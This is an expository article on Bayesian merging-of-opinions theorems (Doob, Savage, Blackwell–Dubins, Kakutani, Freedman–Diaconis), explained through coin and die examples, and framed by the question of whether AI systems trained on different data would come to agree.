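# Do capable reasoners come to agree? Merging of opinions, Bayesian consistency and AI systems trained on different data

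## The claim that capable reasoners agree, and the terms it needs

Some writers on advanced AI argue that sufficiently capable agents will never fight by mistake, because they will come to expect the same outcome from a war. War destroys resources, so two agents who expect the same outcome would both do better by dividing the prize in the proportion the war would have produced and keeping what the fighting would have destroyed.

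The argument is that capable reasoners come to agree, and that agreement leads to peace. Agreement may not be enough for peace, because two agents can know exactly how a war would go and still have no way to make a promise that the other can rely on. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, by Clifton, lists this among several causes of conflict for AGIs (AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level). Whether capable reasoners come to agree is a question for probability theory, and support for the claim would have to come from theorems about Bayesian learners, idealised reasoners who attach a probability to every claim and revise it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. In the best known of these theorems, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two such reasoners with different starting beliefs end up making nearly the same predictions if they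 watch the same endless stream of data and agree about what is possible.

The theorems use a handful of words in exact senses, and a coin is enough to explain nearly all of them.

### One coin, ten tosses

A coin lands heads with some fixed but unknown probability p, called its bias. A Bayesian reasoner begins with a prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing the data in question. For the coin, the prior is a curve over the possible values of p, from 0 to 1, with a total area of 1 under it. The simplest is the flat curve, or uniform prior, under which p is as likely to lie between 0.2 and 0.3 as between 0.8 and 0.9. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) places the prior at the start of an inquiry, and the beliefs that come out of one inquiry can serve as the prior for the next.

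Now the coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. If the bias is p, the probability of that exact sequence is p⁷(1 − p)³. Statisticians call this the likelihood of p. Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, reasonably calls the usage confusing, since a likelihood is the probability of the data given the hypothesis, not the probability of the hypothesis. A bias of 0.7 makes this sequence about 2.3 times as probable as a fair coin does, and about 340 times as probable as a bias of 0.2 does.

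Conditionalisation is the rule that combines the prior with the likelihood to give the posterior. The conditional probability of S given T is P(S and T) divided by P(T). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a reasoner who becomes certain of E, where E is all of the new evidence and had a probability above zero beforehand, should set the new probability of any claim S to its old probability given E. Zero probabilities matter because a reasoner cannot divide by zero, and because a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence.

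For the coin, conditionalising means multiplying the height of the prior curve at each p by the likelihood of that p, then rescaling so that the area is one again. With the uniform prior the area before rescaling is 7! × 3! / 11!, which is 1/1320, so the posterior curve is

1320 p⁷(1 − p)³.

The curve peaks at 0.7. The reasoner forecasts the next toss by averaging p over it, which gives 8/12, or about 0.67. In general, after k heads in n tosses the forecast is (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if the reasoner had seen one extra head and one extra tail before starting.

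Other priors also act like sets of imaginary tosses. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online course in quantitative economics, follows a sceptic whose prior amounts to one head and eight tails and an optimist whose prior amounts to eight heads and one tail. Before any tosses, the sceptic's forecast of heads is 1/9 and the optimist's is 8/9. After both see the same seven heads in ten tosses, their forecasts are 8/19 and 15/19, or 0.42 and 0.79. The gap has roughly halved, from 0.78 to 0.37, but they still disagree despite having seen the same evidence and used the same rule.

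### From a bias to a whole future

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about probabilities for entire sequences of tosses, and the bias p does not appear in it. A prior on p determines those probabilities. Under the uniform prior, two heads have probability 1/3, two tails 1/3, and each mixed order 1/6. A reasoner who is certain that the coin is fair gives each of the four outcomes probability 1/4. Under the uniform prior the tosses are not independent, because a first head is evidence about the coin and raises the probability of a second from 1/2 to 2/3. The same calculation gives a probability to every finite run of tosses, and together these determine the probabilities of events that depend on the whole infinite sequence, such as "the long-run share of heads is above 0.6" (probability 0.4 under the uniform prior). This complete assignment is called a probability measure on infinite sequences.

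Reasoners who have nothing else in common can be compared by their measures. One may think in terms of biases and another in terms of the physics of spinning metal, but both assign probabilities to the same sequences of heads and tails. "Almost surely" means with probability one under a particular measure, which has to be named because the answer can depend on it. Under the measure of a coin with bias 0.65, the long-run share of heads almost surely equals 0.65. Under the uniform-prior reasoner's measure, it almost surely differs from 0.65, because a uniform prior gives any single value probability zero.

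Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two measures give to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. In QuantEcon's example, one agent is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.30, and another is certain that the probability is 0.75. The distance between their forecasts is 0.45 for the next toss. For the next ten tosses it is 0.87, because the first agent gives "six or more heads" a probability of 0.05 and the second gives it 0.92. For all future tosses together it is 1.

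Two measures at distance 1 are mutually singular, meaning that some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. Here that event is a long-run share of 0.30. Either coin can produce any finite run of tosses, so no finite run can prove either agent wrong. The agents are irreconcilable only about the infinite sequence, yet more tosses never bring them closer, because each is already certain of the coin's bias and will not revise it.

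Absolute continuity rules this out. A measure Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Suppose that under Q the coin is certainly fair, while P puts half its weight on a fair coin and spreads the other half evenly over all biases. Then Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, since every event is at least half as probable under P as under Q. But P is not absolutely continuous with respect to Q, because the event that the long-run share of heads is not one half has probability 1/2 under P and zero under Q. The sceptic and the optimist satisfy the condition in both directions, because both their prior curves are above zero everywhere between 0 and 1.

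### Agreement, truth and time

People discussing these theorems tend to conflate three questions: whether two reasoners come to agree with each other, whether they come to the truth, and whether they do either in the time they have.

Reasoners can agree and still be wrong. If two reasoners are both certain that a coin's bias is 0.30, they agree perfectly from the start and will go on agreeing, even if the true bias is 0.75 and the coin lands heads three times in four. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, uses a prior of this kind, with all its weight on a single value, to show how a learning theorem can hold trivially for someone who never learns. If each reasoner's posterior instead concentrates ever more tightly around the true bias, a property statisticians call consistency, the two posteriors must also approach each other.

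The strength of this agreement depends on how far ahead the reasoners are looking. Under strong merging, their probabilities for the whole future become close in total variation distance. Weak merging requires only that their forecasts of the next few observations become close. Liang uses a coin to illustrate the difference between learning its bias and agreeing about every future event at once, including whether more than half of the remaining tosses will be heads.

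QuantEcon's sceptic and optimist can come to agree with each other more closely than with the truth. Suppose they watch a coin whose bias is exactly 0.65. Their forecasts for the next toss both approach 0.65, and their probabilities for the whole future approach each other. But the distance between either agent's probabilities for the whole future and the coin's own stays at 1 after any number of tosses. This is because the coin's long-run share of heads is certain to be 0.65, while each agent's posterior is a smooth curve, which gives that exact figure a probability of zero. So the agents merge strongly with each other and only weakly with the truth. After enough data, the difference hardly matters to anyone betting on the next thousand tosses, but it limits what a theorem can guarantee.

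People confuse the two questions partly because the same mathematics applies to both. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, give two readings of Blackwell and Dubins's result. It is a theorem about consensus if P and Q are two people's opinions, and about accuracy if Q is the process that generates the data. Both readings require absolute continuity, but the condition can hold on one and fail on the other, as it does for the sceptic, the optimist and the coin.

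According to *Essays on Learning and Induction*, Bayesian agents whose priors give probability zero to the same events are certain, in the sense of assigning probability one, that shared information will bring their posteriors together. The theorems don't guarantee that this will happen, because the actual world may not be among the futures the agents allow for. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* treats convergence to the truth as a basic norm that Bayesian priors have to meet, rather than a consequence of other rules of rationality.

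The claim also needs a time scale, because forecasts of the next toss can agree long before forecasts of the whole future do. In QuantEcon's simulation of a coin with bias 0.65, the distance between the sceptic's and the optimist's forecasts of the whole future fell from 0.99 to 0.23 in 600 tosses. By then their forecasts for the next toss differed by only about 0.01. QuantEcon's approximation for this coin puts the distance over the whole future at 5.85 divided by the square root of the number of tosses, so reaching 0.01 would take roughly 340,000 tosses. In eighty further runs, with the bias drawn each time from the sceptic's prior, the average distance was 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. The slowest runs had a bias below 0.004, where the optimist's prior put almost no probability.

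A short list of candidates makes learning much faster. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) restates the standard result that if a Bayesian considers finitely many models and one of them is true, the posterior probability of the true one goes to 1 almost surely, under the process that generates the data, and the forecasts converge to the truth at an exponential rate. Liang works through the case of two candidates. Suppose a coin's bias toward heads is either 0.75 or 0.25. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three. Seven heads in ten tosses therefore multiply the odds by 3⁴, or 81, and a reasoner who began at even odds is now 98.8% sure that the bias is 0.75. The reasoner learns this quickly because they ruled out every other bias in advance.

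### What a learned system would need

A learned system is an AI system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The data are its corpus, which for a large language model is an enormous body of text. Given the text so far, a language model forecasts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, by assigning a probability to each possible token. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the successive tokens of a passage gives the probability of the passage, just as multiplying the successive forecasts for a coin gives the probability of a run of tosses. A language model therefore defines a probability measure on sequences of tokens, and one can ask of two models, as of the sceptic and the optimist, how far apart their measures are and whether more text brings them together.

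Whether the theorems have anything to say about the answer depends on five preconditions.

1. The same data. Blackwell and Dubins's reasoners watch one stream. Reasoners who watch different tosses of one coin may still end up agreeing, but only because each of them learns the bias, so that agreement then depends on both finding the truth. Two language models trained on different corpora have not even seen tosses of quite the same coin.

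2. Bayesian updating. The new probabilities have to be the old ones conditional on the data. Developers train a language model by adjusting its numerical parameters in small steps so that it forecasts its corpus better. That procedure is not conditionalisation, though it may come near it in some respects.

3. Agreement on what is possible, which in the theorem means absolute continuity. Pomatto and colleagues show that this is close to being necessary as well as sufficient: if P merges with Q, and every finite run of data has positive probability under P, then Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P.

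4. A true hypothesis in the model class, the set of hypotheses to which a reasoner gives any probability. If the coin's bias drifts as the metal wears, no fixed p is correct and the class is misspecified. Even a class that contains the truth may give it no weight of its own, as the sceptic's smooth curve gives none to exactly 0.65. A prior that does put positive weight on the process generating the data has what game theorists call a grain of truth, and with one the reasoner's forecasts for the whole future do merge with reality. Two reasoners can agree without meeting this precondition, but then nothing ensures that they agree on something true.

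5. Enough data. The theorems describe what happens in the limit, and the sceptic and the optimist were still visibly apart after 2,000 tosses of a very simple coin. A war between two advanced AI systems would have no earlier tosses to learn from at all, only whatever the two sides could infer from other kinds of evidence.

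## 1949–1962: Doob, Savage, and Blackwell and Dubins prove convergence

The early convergence theorems were about a single reasoner approaching the truth. Laplace proved the first, according to *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008), and in 1949 the American mathematician Joseph Doob proved one that covers almost any kind of repeated observation. The statistician Leonard Savage then used convergence to defend a philosophy of probability, and Blackwell and Dubins took up the case of two reasoners with different priors.

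### Doob: one reasoner and the true parameter

Doob's setting has a parameter θ, such as the bias of a coin, and a distribution P_θ of a single observation for each value of θ. The value of θ is drawn at random from the reasoner's own prior, and the observations are then drawn independently from P_θ. Apart from a technical condition, Doob assumes only that different values of θ give different distributions, a property called identifiability.

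According to Doob's theorem, as stated in Miller (2018), *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, the posterior concentrates around the true parameter for all parameter values except a set to which the prior gives probability zero. If θ₀ is outside that set and the data come from P_θ₀, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of θ₀ tends to 1, almost surely under P_θ₀.

Doob's own justification was "hardly even a sketch", in Miller's words, but the idea is simple. It concerns how a reasoner's probability for a claim about θ, for instance that a coin favours heads, changes with the evidence. Under a uniform prior this probability starts at 1/2. A first head would raise it to 3/4 and a first tail would lower it to 1/4, and the reasoner thinks the two equally likely, so the expected next value is also 1/2. The same holds at every stage, because a reasoner who expected the evidence to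 raise a probability on average should have raised it already. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value is a martingale, and Doob's convergence theorem implies that a martingale confined between 0 and 1 almost surely converges to a limit. Here the limit is the probability the reasoner would hold after seeing the entire infinite sequence of observations.

The remaining step is to show that the infinite sequence determines whether the claim is true. For a coin it does, because the long-run share of heads is the bias. In general, by the law of large numbers, the long-run frequency of every event gives its probability. Those probabilities together make up P_θ, which determines θ because the model is identifiable. Most of Miller's work goes into showing that this map from data to parameter is regular enough for conditional probabilities to make sense.

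All of this holds with probability one when both the parameter and the data are random. The probability of failure given θ, averaged over the prior, is therefore zero. Since probabilities cannot be negative, the probability of failure is zero for every θ outside a set of prior probability zero.

How much that exception matters depends on the prior. Doob's theorem fully applies to a reasoner whose prior is flat between 0 and 1/2 and zero above, but if the coin's bias is 0.65, the posterior concentrates just below 1/2 and stays there. Miller replies that critics who point to such cases have chosen a bad prior. If θ consists of finitely many numbers and the prior density is positive everywhere, the values at which learning can fail have total length, area or volume zero. Miller concedes that the theorem does not guarantee learning at any particular value of θ, and that when θ has infinitely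 many dimensions the exceptional set can be very large even under a sensible-looking prior, as David Freedman found in 1963.

### Savage: agreement as a defence of subjective probability

In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) set out the personalistic view, on which a probability is one person's degree of confidence, shown in how that person acts under uncertainty. On this view, people can use the mathematics of probability to find inconsistencies in their own opinions. Savage imagines someone who thinks all 32 outcomes of five coin tosses equally probable and also thinks four or five heads more probable than heads on the first two tosses. The first opinion implies a probability of 6/32 for four or five heads and 8/32 for heads on the first two tosses, which contradicts the second. The person has to give up at least one of these opinions, but the theory does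 not determine which.

Two scientists can therefore satisfy every rule and still hold opposite opinions about whether a drug works, and critics complained that the theory was too permissive to be a theory of scientific inference. The standard reply is that opinions converge. As Stewart and Nielsen summarise it in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, priors that are similar enough reach consensus on a shared stream of evidence, so the initial subjectivity is only temporary. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, call this argument a familiar defence of the personalist theory.

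Savage's argument covers finitely many rival hypotheses and repeated independent observations. The investigators must agree on which hypotheses have probability zero and on how probable each observation is under each hypothesis, and no two hypotheses may make the same predictions. Their priors can otherwise differ in any way.

Suppose H₁ is true and H₂ is a rival, and let f₁(x) and f₂(x) be the probabilities they give to an observation x. Each observation multiplies the odds on H₁ against H₂ by f₁(x)/f₂(x). Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

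log odds after n observations = log prior odds + Σ log [f₁(xᵢ)/f₂(xᵢ)].

When H₁ is true, the average term in the sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-likelihood lost per observation by using one distribution when another is true. It is positive whenever the two distributions differ, so by the law of large numbers the sum grows in proportion to n, while the prior odds contribute a fixed amount. Any prior that gives H₁ a nonzero probability eventually loses its influence.

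If a coin's bias is either 0.75 or 0.25, the KL divergence between the two hypotheses is about 0.55 per toss, in natural logarithms. An investigator who starts at a million to one against the truth has to overcome log odds of 13.8, which takes about 25 tosses on average. About nine more tosses bring the odds to 99 to 1 in favour. An investigator who started at even odds will be more certain by then, but the remaining difference between the two has no practical importance.

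Savage extended the idea to a coin with a continuous range of possible biases. He wrote that the person is very sure that after a long run of tosses they will give nearly all their probability to the immediate neighbourhood of the true bias. But he had noted a few lines earlier that if the person starts out virtually certain that the bias lies outside some set, "no amount of evidence can alter that opinion."

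### Blackwell and Dubins: two reasoners and the whole future

Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 paper cites Savage's discussion as earlier work on convergence of opinion, but it generalises a result about digits that one of them had proved. In a simple example, two people hear the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1 read out in order. One thinks the number is uniformly distributed, so she treats the digits as tosses of a fair coin. The other's density at x is 2x, so he expects larger numbers and gives the first digit a 3/4 probability of being 1. The total variation distance between their measures is 0.25. After ten digits both know the number to within a thousandth, and the second person's density is almost flat over such a short interval. If the number is near 0.7, the distance between their forecasts of all the remaining digits has fallen below 0.0002.

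Blackwell and Dubins replaced the digits with any sequence of observations. Let P and Q be probability measures on infinite sequences, and let dₙ be the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future once both have seen the first n observations:

dₙ = the largest value, over all future events A, of |P(A | x₁…xₙ) − Q(A | x₁…xₙ)|.

Blackwell and Dubins proved that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ → 0, Q-almost surely. They assumed that all probabilities are countably additive, so the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. They also assumed that P supplies a forecast after every possible past, which they thought true of every natural probability they knew. The theorem does not involve parameters, hypotheses or independent trials, so the stream could be weather, prices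 or the words of a book.

The proof that QuantEcon gives follows one number, the likelihood ratio

Zₙ = Q(x₁…xₙ) / P(x₁…xₙ),

which records how much better Q has predicted the data so far than P has. It starts at 1. Let Q be the sceptic, whose first forecast of heads is 1/9, and P the optimist, whose first forecast is 8/9. A first head takes the ratio to 1/8 and a first tail takes it to 8. The optimist gives these outcomes probabilities 8/9 and 1/9, so by the optimist's reckoning the expected value of Z₁ is 1/9 + 8/9, which is 1. The same cancellation happens after any history. P's probabilities in the denominator cancel those used for the average and leave Q's probabilities, which add up to one. So Zₙ is a martingale under P. It is also never negative, and that is enough for it to converge, P-almost surely, to a finite limit.

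If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then Q has a density Z with respect to P. Z is a function of the whole infinite sequence, and the Q-probability of any event is the P-average of Z over that event. Zₙ is then P's expectation of Z given the first n observations, and it converges to Z because the observations eventually reveal the entire sequence. Without absolute continuity the ratio still converges, but its limit may no longer give Q's probabilities. For example, if P is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.30 and Q is certain that the probability is 0.75, then under P the ratio typically shrinks by about 36% a toss and goes to zero. Its expected value remains 1 throughout, because increasingly rare sequences with many heads would make it enormous.

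The distance dₙ has a simple expression in terms of Z. After n observations, the ratio of Q's probability to P's for what is still to come is Z/Zₙ, the total ratio divided by the part that the past has already contributed. Total variation distance is half the average gap, under P, between such a ratio and 1. Hence

dₙ = E_P[ |Z − Zₙ| given x₁…xₙ ] / (2Zₙ),

where E_P means the average under P. The disagreement about the future is, in effect, the distance that P expects the likelihood ratio still to travel, relative to its present size.

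The denominator Zₙ converges to a positive number with Q-probability one. It converges to Z with P-probability one, and therefore with Q-probability one, because every event with P-probability zero also has Q-probability zero. Z may equal zero on some sequences, but the Q-probability of that set of sequences is the integral of Z over it under P, which is zero.

The numerator needs more care. Zₙ approaches Z along the sequence that actually occurs, but the numerator averages over every continuation that P still allows, and Z might be huge on a few of them. We can limit their effect by choosing a cap M and splitting Z into U, the smaller of Z and M, and V, any excess of Z over M. If Uₙ and Vₙ are P's expectations of U and V given the data so far, the numerator is at most 2Vₙ plus P's expectation of |U − Uₙ| given the same data.

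Vₙ is a martingale that converges to V, so the second term tends to 2V. For the first term, let W be the largest gap between U and its forecasts at any time from step m onwards. Once n passes m, the first term is no larger than P's expectation of W given the data. The cap keeps W bounded, so this expectation is finite and converges to W as n grows. W shrinks to zero as m increases, because the forecasts of U converge to U. In the limit, then, the numerator is no larger than 2V, where V is the excess of Z over M. This holds for every M, and Z is finite, so choosing M above Z makes V zero. The numerator therefore goes to zero while the denominator does not, so dₙ goes to zero.

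These results still allow shared evidence to push two people apart before it brings them together. In an example from QuantEcon, P gives each of five possible states probability 0.2, while Q gives them probabilities 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The distance between P and Q is 0.20 at first. An observation then reveals whether the state is among the first two or the last three, and the expected distance afterwards is 0.23 under Q and 0.30 under P.

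### Whose certainty

The theorem assumes that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P and proves convergence with probability one under Q. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the same proof works with P and Q exchanged, so each reasoner is certain that they will come to agree. Blackwell and Dubins interpret this to mean that two people who agree only on which events have positive probability are both sure that, after enough observations, their opinions will become close and remain so. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, a lecture that reproduces part of the paper, ranks the theorem among Blackwell's three cornerstones and describes it as a result about rational agents who are "not too opinionated".

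Absolute continuity is easy to check for coins. Savage pointed out to Blackwell and Dubins that when each measure comes from a prior on a parameter, and observations are independent given the parameter, one measure is absolutely continuous with respect to another exactly when its prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's prior. A narrow reasoner with a flat prior on biases from 0 to 1/2 is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to a wide reasoner with a flat prior from 0 to 1, but not the other way round. After any number of tosses, the distance between their opinions equals the wide reasoner's current probability that the bias exceeds 1/2. At the start, the narrow reasoner is certain that they will come to agree, while the wide reasoner gives this a probability of one half. QuantEcon simulated forty coins with biases drawn from the wide prior, tossing each 3,000 times.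 The distance went to 0 for every coin with a bias below 1/2 and to 1 for every coin with a bias above it.

Blackwell and Dubins add the caution that opinions merge because of shared data, not the passage of time. Suppose two people know that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.75 or 0.25. One gives the higher value a probability of 0.2, and the other gives it 0.8. Their forecasts of heads on the first toss are then 0.35 and 0.65. If neither sees any tosses, their forecasts for the millionth toss are still 0.35 and 0.65.

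### The sceptic and the optimist again

The sceptic's prior is Beta(1, 8) and the optimist's is Beta(8, 1), where the two parameters count imaginary heads and tails. After k heads in n tosses, their probabilities of heads on the next toss are (k + 1)/(n + 9) and (k + 8)/(n + 9), so the gap between them is exactly 7/(n + 9), regardless of how many heads came up. That is why the gap was so small after 600 tosses, when the distance between their forecasts of the whole future was still 0.23.

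That distance is so much larger because the whole sequence of future tosses determines the bias exactly, so the distance between the two forecasts of that sequence equals the distance between the two posterior curves for the bias. Each curve has a standard deviation of about √(0.65 × 0.35 / n), which is 0.019 at 600 tosses. Their centres are 0.0115 apart, or about six tenths of a standard deviation, so the curves still differ noticeably. The offset shrinks like 1/n but the standard deviation shrinks like 1/√n, so the distance can fall no faster than their ratio, which is of order 1/√n.

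The likelihood ratio converges, as the proof requires. With these priors its limit is ((1 − p)/p)⁷, where p is the long-run share of heads. At p = 0.65 the natural logarithm of the limit is −4.33, and after 600 tosses QuantEcon's simulation had reached −4.07. By then the optimist had given the observed sequence nearly sixty times the probability that the sceptic had. The ratio stays far from 1, so the optimist's better record of prediction never disappears, but the two agree about the future because the ratio has almost stopped changing.

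A coin with a fixed bias is outside the theorem's guarantee, for a reason explained below. The theorem does make the sceptic certain of agreement when the bias is drawn from the sceptic's prior, as it was in QuantEcon's eighty further runs. Even there, the distance was below 0.30 in only 14% of the runs after 500 tosses, and in 68% after 2,000. The slowest runs were those with the smallest biases, because the relevant quantity of data in such cases is the number of heads. At a bias of 0.0016, 2,000 tosses yield about three heads. The sceptic adds one imaginary head to these and the optimist adds eight, so the optimist's estimate is still almost three times the sceptic's.

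### Differences that last and differences that fade

Savage had described people like the two agents who are certain that the bias is 0.30 and 0.75 respectively and never come any closer to agreeing. In his account, a person regards past tosses as irrelevant to future ones exactly when their prior puts all its weight on a single bias.

Reasoners who do not learn can still merge if their disagreement is about something temporary. In 1948 the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani worked out exactly when this happens for measures that treat successive observations as independent. For the m-th observation, let ρₘ be the sum (or integral), over possible outcomes, of the square root of the product of the probabilities the two reasoners assign. This number is 1 if the two forecasts are identical and 0 if they are mutually singular. If the two forecasts for each observation agree on what is possible, the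 measures on the infinite sequence are absolutely continuous in both directions when the sum of 1 − ρₘ over all m is finite, and mutually singular when it is infinite.

QuantEcon applies this to two forecasters of an instrument's readings. P expects every reading to follow a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. Q expects the m-th reading to follow the same curve, but centred on μₘ. The shortfall is roughly μₘ²/8 when μₘ is small, so their forecasts merge only if the sum of the μₘ² is finite. The table shows three cases after 100 readings.

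| Centre Q expects for reading m | Distance, next reading | Distance, whole future |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 2/√m | 0.08 | 1 |
| 2/m | 0.008 | 0.08 |

In the middle case, the forecasts of the next reading, or of any fixed number of readings, become arbitrarily close. But the forecasts of the whole future stay as far apart as two measures can be, because the small differences that remain are always enough, taken together, to tell the two apart eventually. This is weak merging without strong merging, a distinction that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in *Weak and strong merging of opinions* (1994).

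Weak merging is enough for most practical purposes, since few decisions depend on an infinite future, and it is easier to obtain. In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1996) relaxed the requirement further, to agreement about the near future at almost all times. They found that this can hold without absolute continuity, as long as one measure spreads its probability suitably around the other.

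### The limits of the guarantee

Blackwell and Dubins's conclusion holds with probability one by the reasoners' own measures, so it may not cover a particular world. Before the first toss, the sceptic and the optimist both give probability zero to a long-run share of exactly 0.65. If the coin's bias is exactly 0.65, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the sequence it produces. The same is true of any other fixed bias under a smooth prior, and Doob's theorem has the same gap, because such a prior gives probability zero to every single value of θ.

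The simulated agents merged anyway, and QuantEcon attributes this to a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. For a fixed coin whose bias p is strictly between 0 and 1, it implies that agents with any smooth positive priors have posteriors that approach the same bell curve, and therefore each other. After n flips, that curve is centred on the observed share of heads and has variance p(1 − p)/n. This argument relies on the simple, one-parameter structure of the coin problem, which Blackwell and Dubins did not need.

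Stewart and Nielsen restate a companion result, also a consequence of Doob's work on martingales. For any event that the observations will settle, a coherent reasoner must give probability one to their own forecasts converging to the correct answer. Because this follows from coherence alone, it holds even for reasoners with terrible priors, so a reasoner's certainty of eventual success is no evidence that their prior was good. The same problem weakens Savage's defence. The critic of subjective probability wanted to know whether scientists will agree, and the theorem shows only that they must expect to.

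The sceptic and the optimist merge strongly with each other but not with the truth, because neither prior has a grain of truth. In problems like theirs, where observations are independent and the parameter is identifiable, a reasoner can merge strongly with the truth only if their prior puts positive weight on the exact true value. Suppose the coin is fair, and a reasoner gives half their prior weight to a fair coin and spreads the other half evenly over all biases. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the weight on the fair coin is 0.89, and the distance from the truth is the remaining 0.11. After 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the distance is about 0.01. If the bias were 0.51 instead, the distance would stay at 1 however many tosses the reasoner saw, even though their forecasts of the next toss would become excellent.

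Another difficulty is that Savage's axioms do not require countable additivity, which Blackwell and Dubins assume. Pomatto and colleagues show that some reasoners satisfy the axioms and agree on what is possible, yet their opinions never merge. In their example, two reasoners give the same probability to every finite run of data but different probabilities to some event that depends on infinitely many observations. A third reasoner's probabilities are a mixture of theirs. No finite run of data can favour one component of the mixture over the other, so the third reasoner never merges with either of the first two. Savage's defence therefore needs an assumption that his theory of rational choice leaves optional.

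The theorem gives no rate, and no single rate could cover every case. For the binary digits, the distance roughly halves with each digit, while for the coin it falls like 1/√n. Merging can also be much slower. If the second forecaster of the instrument's readings expects the m-th reading to have a centre of 1/(√m × ln m), the squares of these centres have a finite sum, so the theorem applies and the two forecasters must merge. But the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is still about 0.18 after a hundred readings and 0.11 after a million.

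## 1963–1986: Freedman and Diaconis show Bayesians settling on wrong answers

Doob's theorem guarantees that a reasoner will learn the truth, except on a set of parameter values to which the reasoner's prior gives probability zero. In 1963 David Freedman proved in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* that when an observation can take only finitely many values, as with a coin or a die, the posterior concentrates on the truth exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. So in these cases, a reasoner whose prior covers all the possibilities without gaps will learn the truth, whatever it is.

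In Freedman's account, whether the exception in Doob's theorem matters depends on where the parameter comes from. If it comes from a random draw whose probabilities the statistician knows, the theorem is completely satisfactory. But a statistician who treats the parameter as fixed and unknown, and chose the prior for ease of calculation, needs to know for which values Bayesian updating fails. Freedman showed that when an observation can take infinitely many values, even a prior with no gaps can fail.

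### A die with infinitely many faces

The simplest case is the "infinite die" in Diaconis and Freedman's *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986). Each roll gives a positive whole number, and the unknown parameter is the entire list of probabilities for 1, 2, 3 and so on. Two lists count as close if their first k probabilities nearly agree, for some large k.

A distribution close to the truth predicts nearly as well as the truth when a die has six faces, but it may not when the die has infinitely many. For example, a distribution can match the truth to ten decimal places on the first thousand faces but give face 1,001 a probability of zero, so it fails completely the first time that face comes up.

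Freedman's best-known example uses geometric distributions. A process starts at 1 and, at each number, stops with probability 1/4 or otherwise moves to the next. The number where it stops has a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4 and an average of 4. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution. Yet when the data come from it, the posterior almost surely converges to certainty that the parameter is 3/4, which would make the average about 1.33. The same construction can make the posterior converge on any other wrong distribution, and it works for any true distribution that gives positive probability to infinitely many numbers.

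A simplified version puts half the prior probability on the wrong answer, the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, and spreads the other half over truncated copies of the truth. Copy m is the true distribution conditional on the result being at most m, and its weight is proportional to e^(−2^m). Copies with large m are arbitrarily close to the truth, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. But copy m assigns zero probability to numbers above m, so the first such number eliminates it.

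After 1,000 rolls the largest number so far is typically about 25, so only copies from about the 25th onwards survive. Their combined prior weight is about e^(−34,000,000). The rolls favour the truth over the wrong answer at an average rate equal to the KL divergence between them, 2 ln 3 or about 2.2 per roll, which gives a factor of about e^2,200 after 1,000 rolls. This is far too little to offset the surviving copies' low prior weight. That weight also shrinks faster than the evidence for the truth grows, so more rolls only make the reasoner surer of the wrong answer.

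Freedman argued that the method can fail because finite data bear on only finitely many outcomes, while the posterior has to give probabilities to every possible outcome. It breaks down if the prior has "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails".

### How rare the consistent cases are

The prior in this example depends on the true distribution, and some critics objected to Freedman's prior for the same reason. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, recounts their objection that if someone must know the true distribution to build a prior that misses it, the example proves only that such a failure can be arranged deliberately.

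Freedman answered in 1965 with a construction that does not depend on the true distribution. The prior puts some weight on a distribution Q, which can be any distribution that gives every number a positive probability. It spreads the rest over a finite list of distributions, each of which gives at least one number probability zero. If the true distribution gives every number a positive probability, the rolls will eventually rule out every distribution on the list. From then on the posterior probability of Q is exactly 1, so unless Q is the true distribution, the reasoner is certain of something false.

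Any prior can be closely approximated by a prior of this kind, because a long enough list can imitate any spread of opinion and the weight on Q can be one in a million. Freedman used this to prove that the pairs of true distribution and prior for which the posterior is consistent form a set of the first category.

A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that misses the set. A set is meagre, or of the first category, if countably many closed, nowhere dense sets cover it. Mathematicians treat meagre sets as negligible, much as they treat sets of probability zero. According to *Bayesian Orgulity*, people call a property typical when the objects lacking it form a negligible set in some appropriate sense, so whether a property counts as typical can depend on the sense chosen.

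Coin tosses show how much the two senses can differ. If a coin has a fixed bias, the share of heads almost surely settles down to a limit. But the sequences with that property are of the first category among all infinite sequences. Any finite run can continue with enough heads to bring the share above 0.9, then enough tails to bring it below 0.1, and so on forever, and sequences that keep swinging like this are topologically typical. This doesn't mean that real coins have no long-run frequency, and Freedman's theorem likewise doesn't make it probable that a given Bayesian will fail. Doob's theorem still holds for every prior, so every Bayesian is still certain of their own success.

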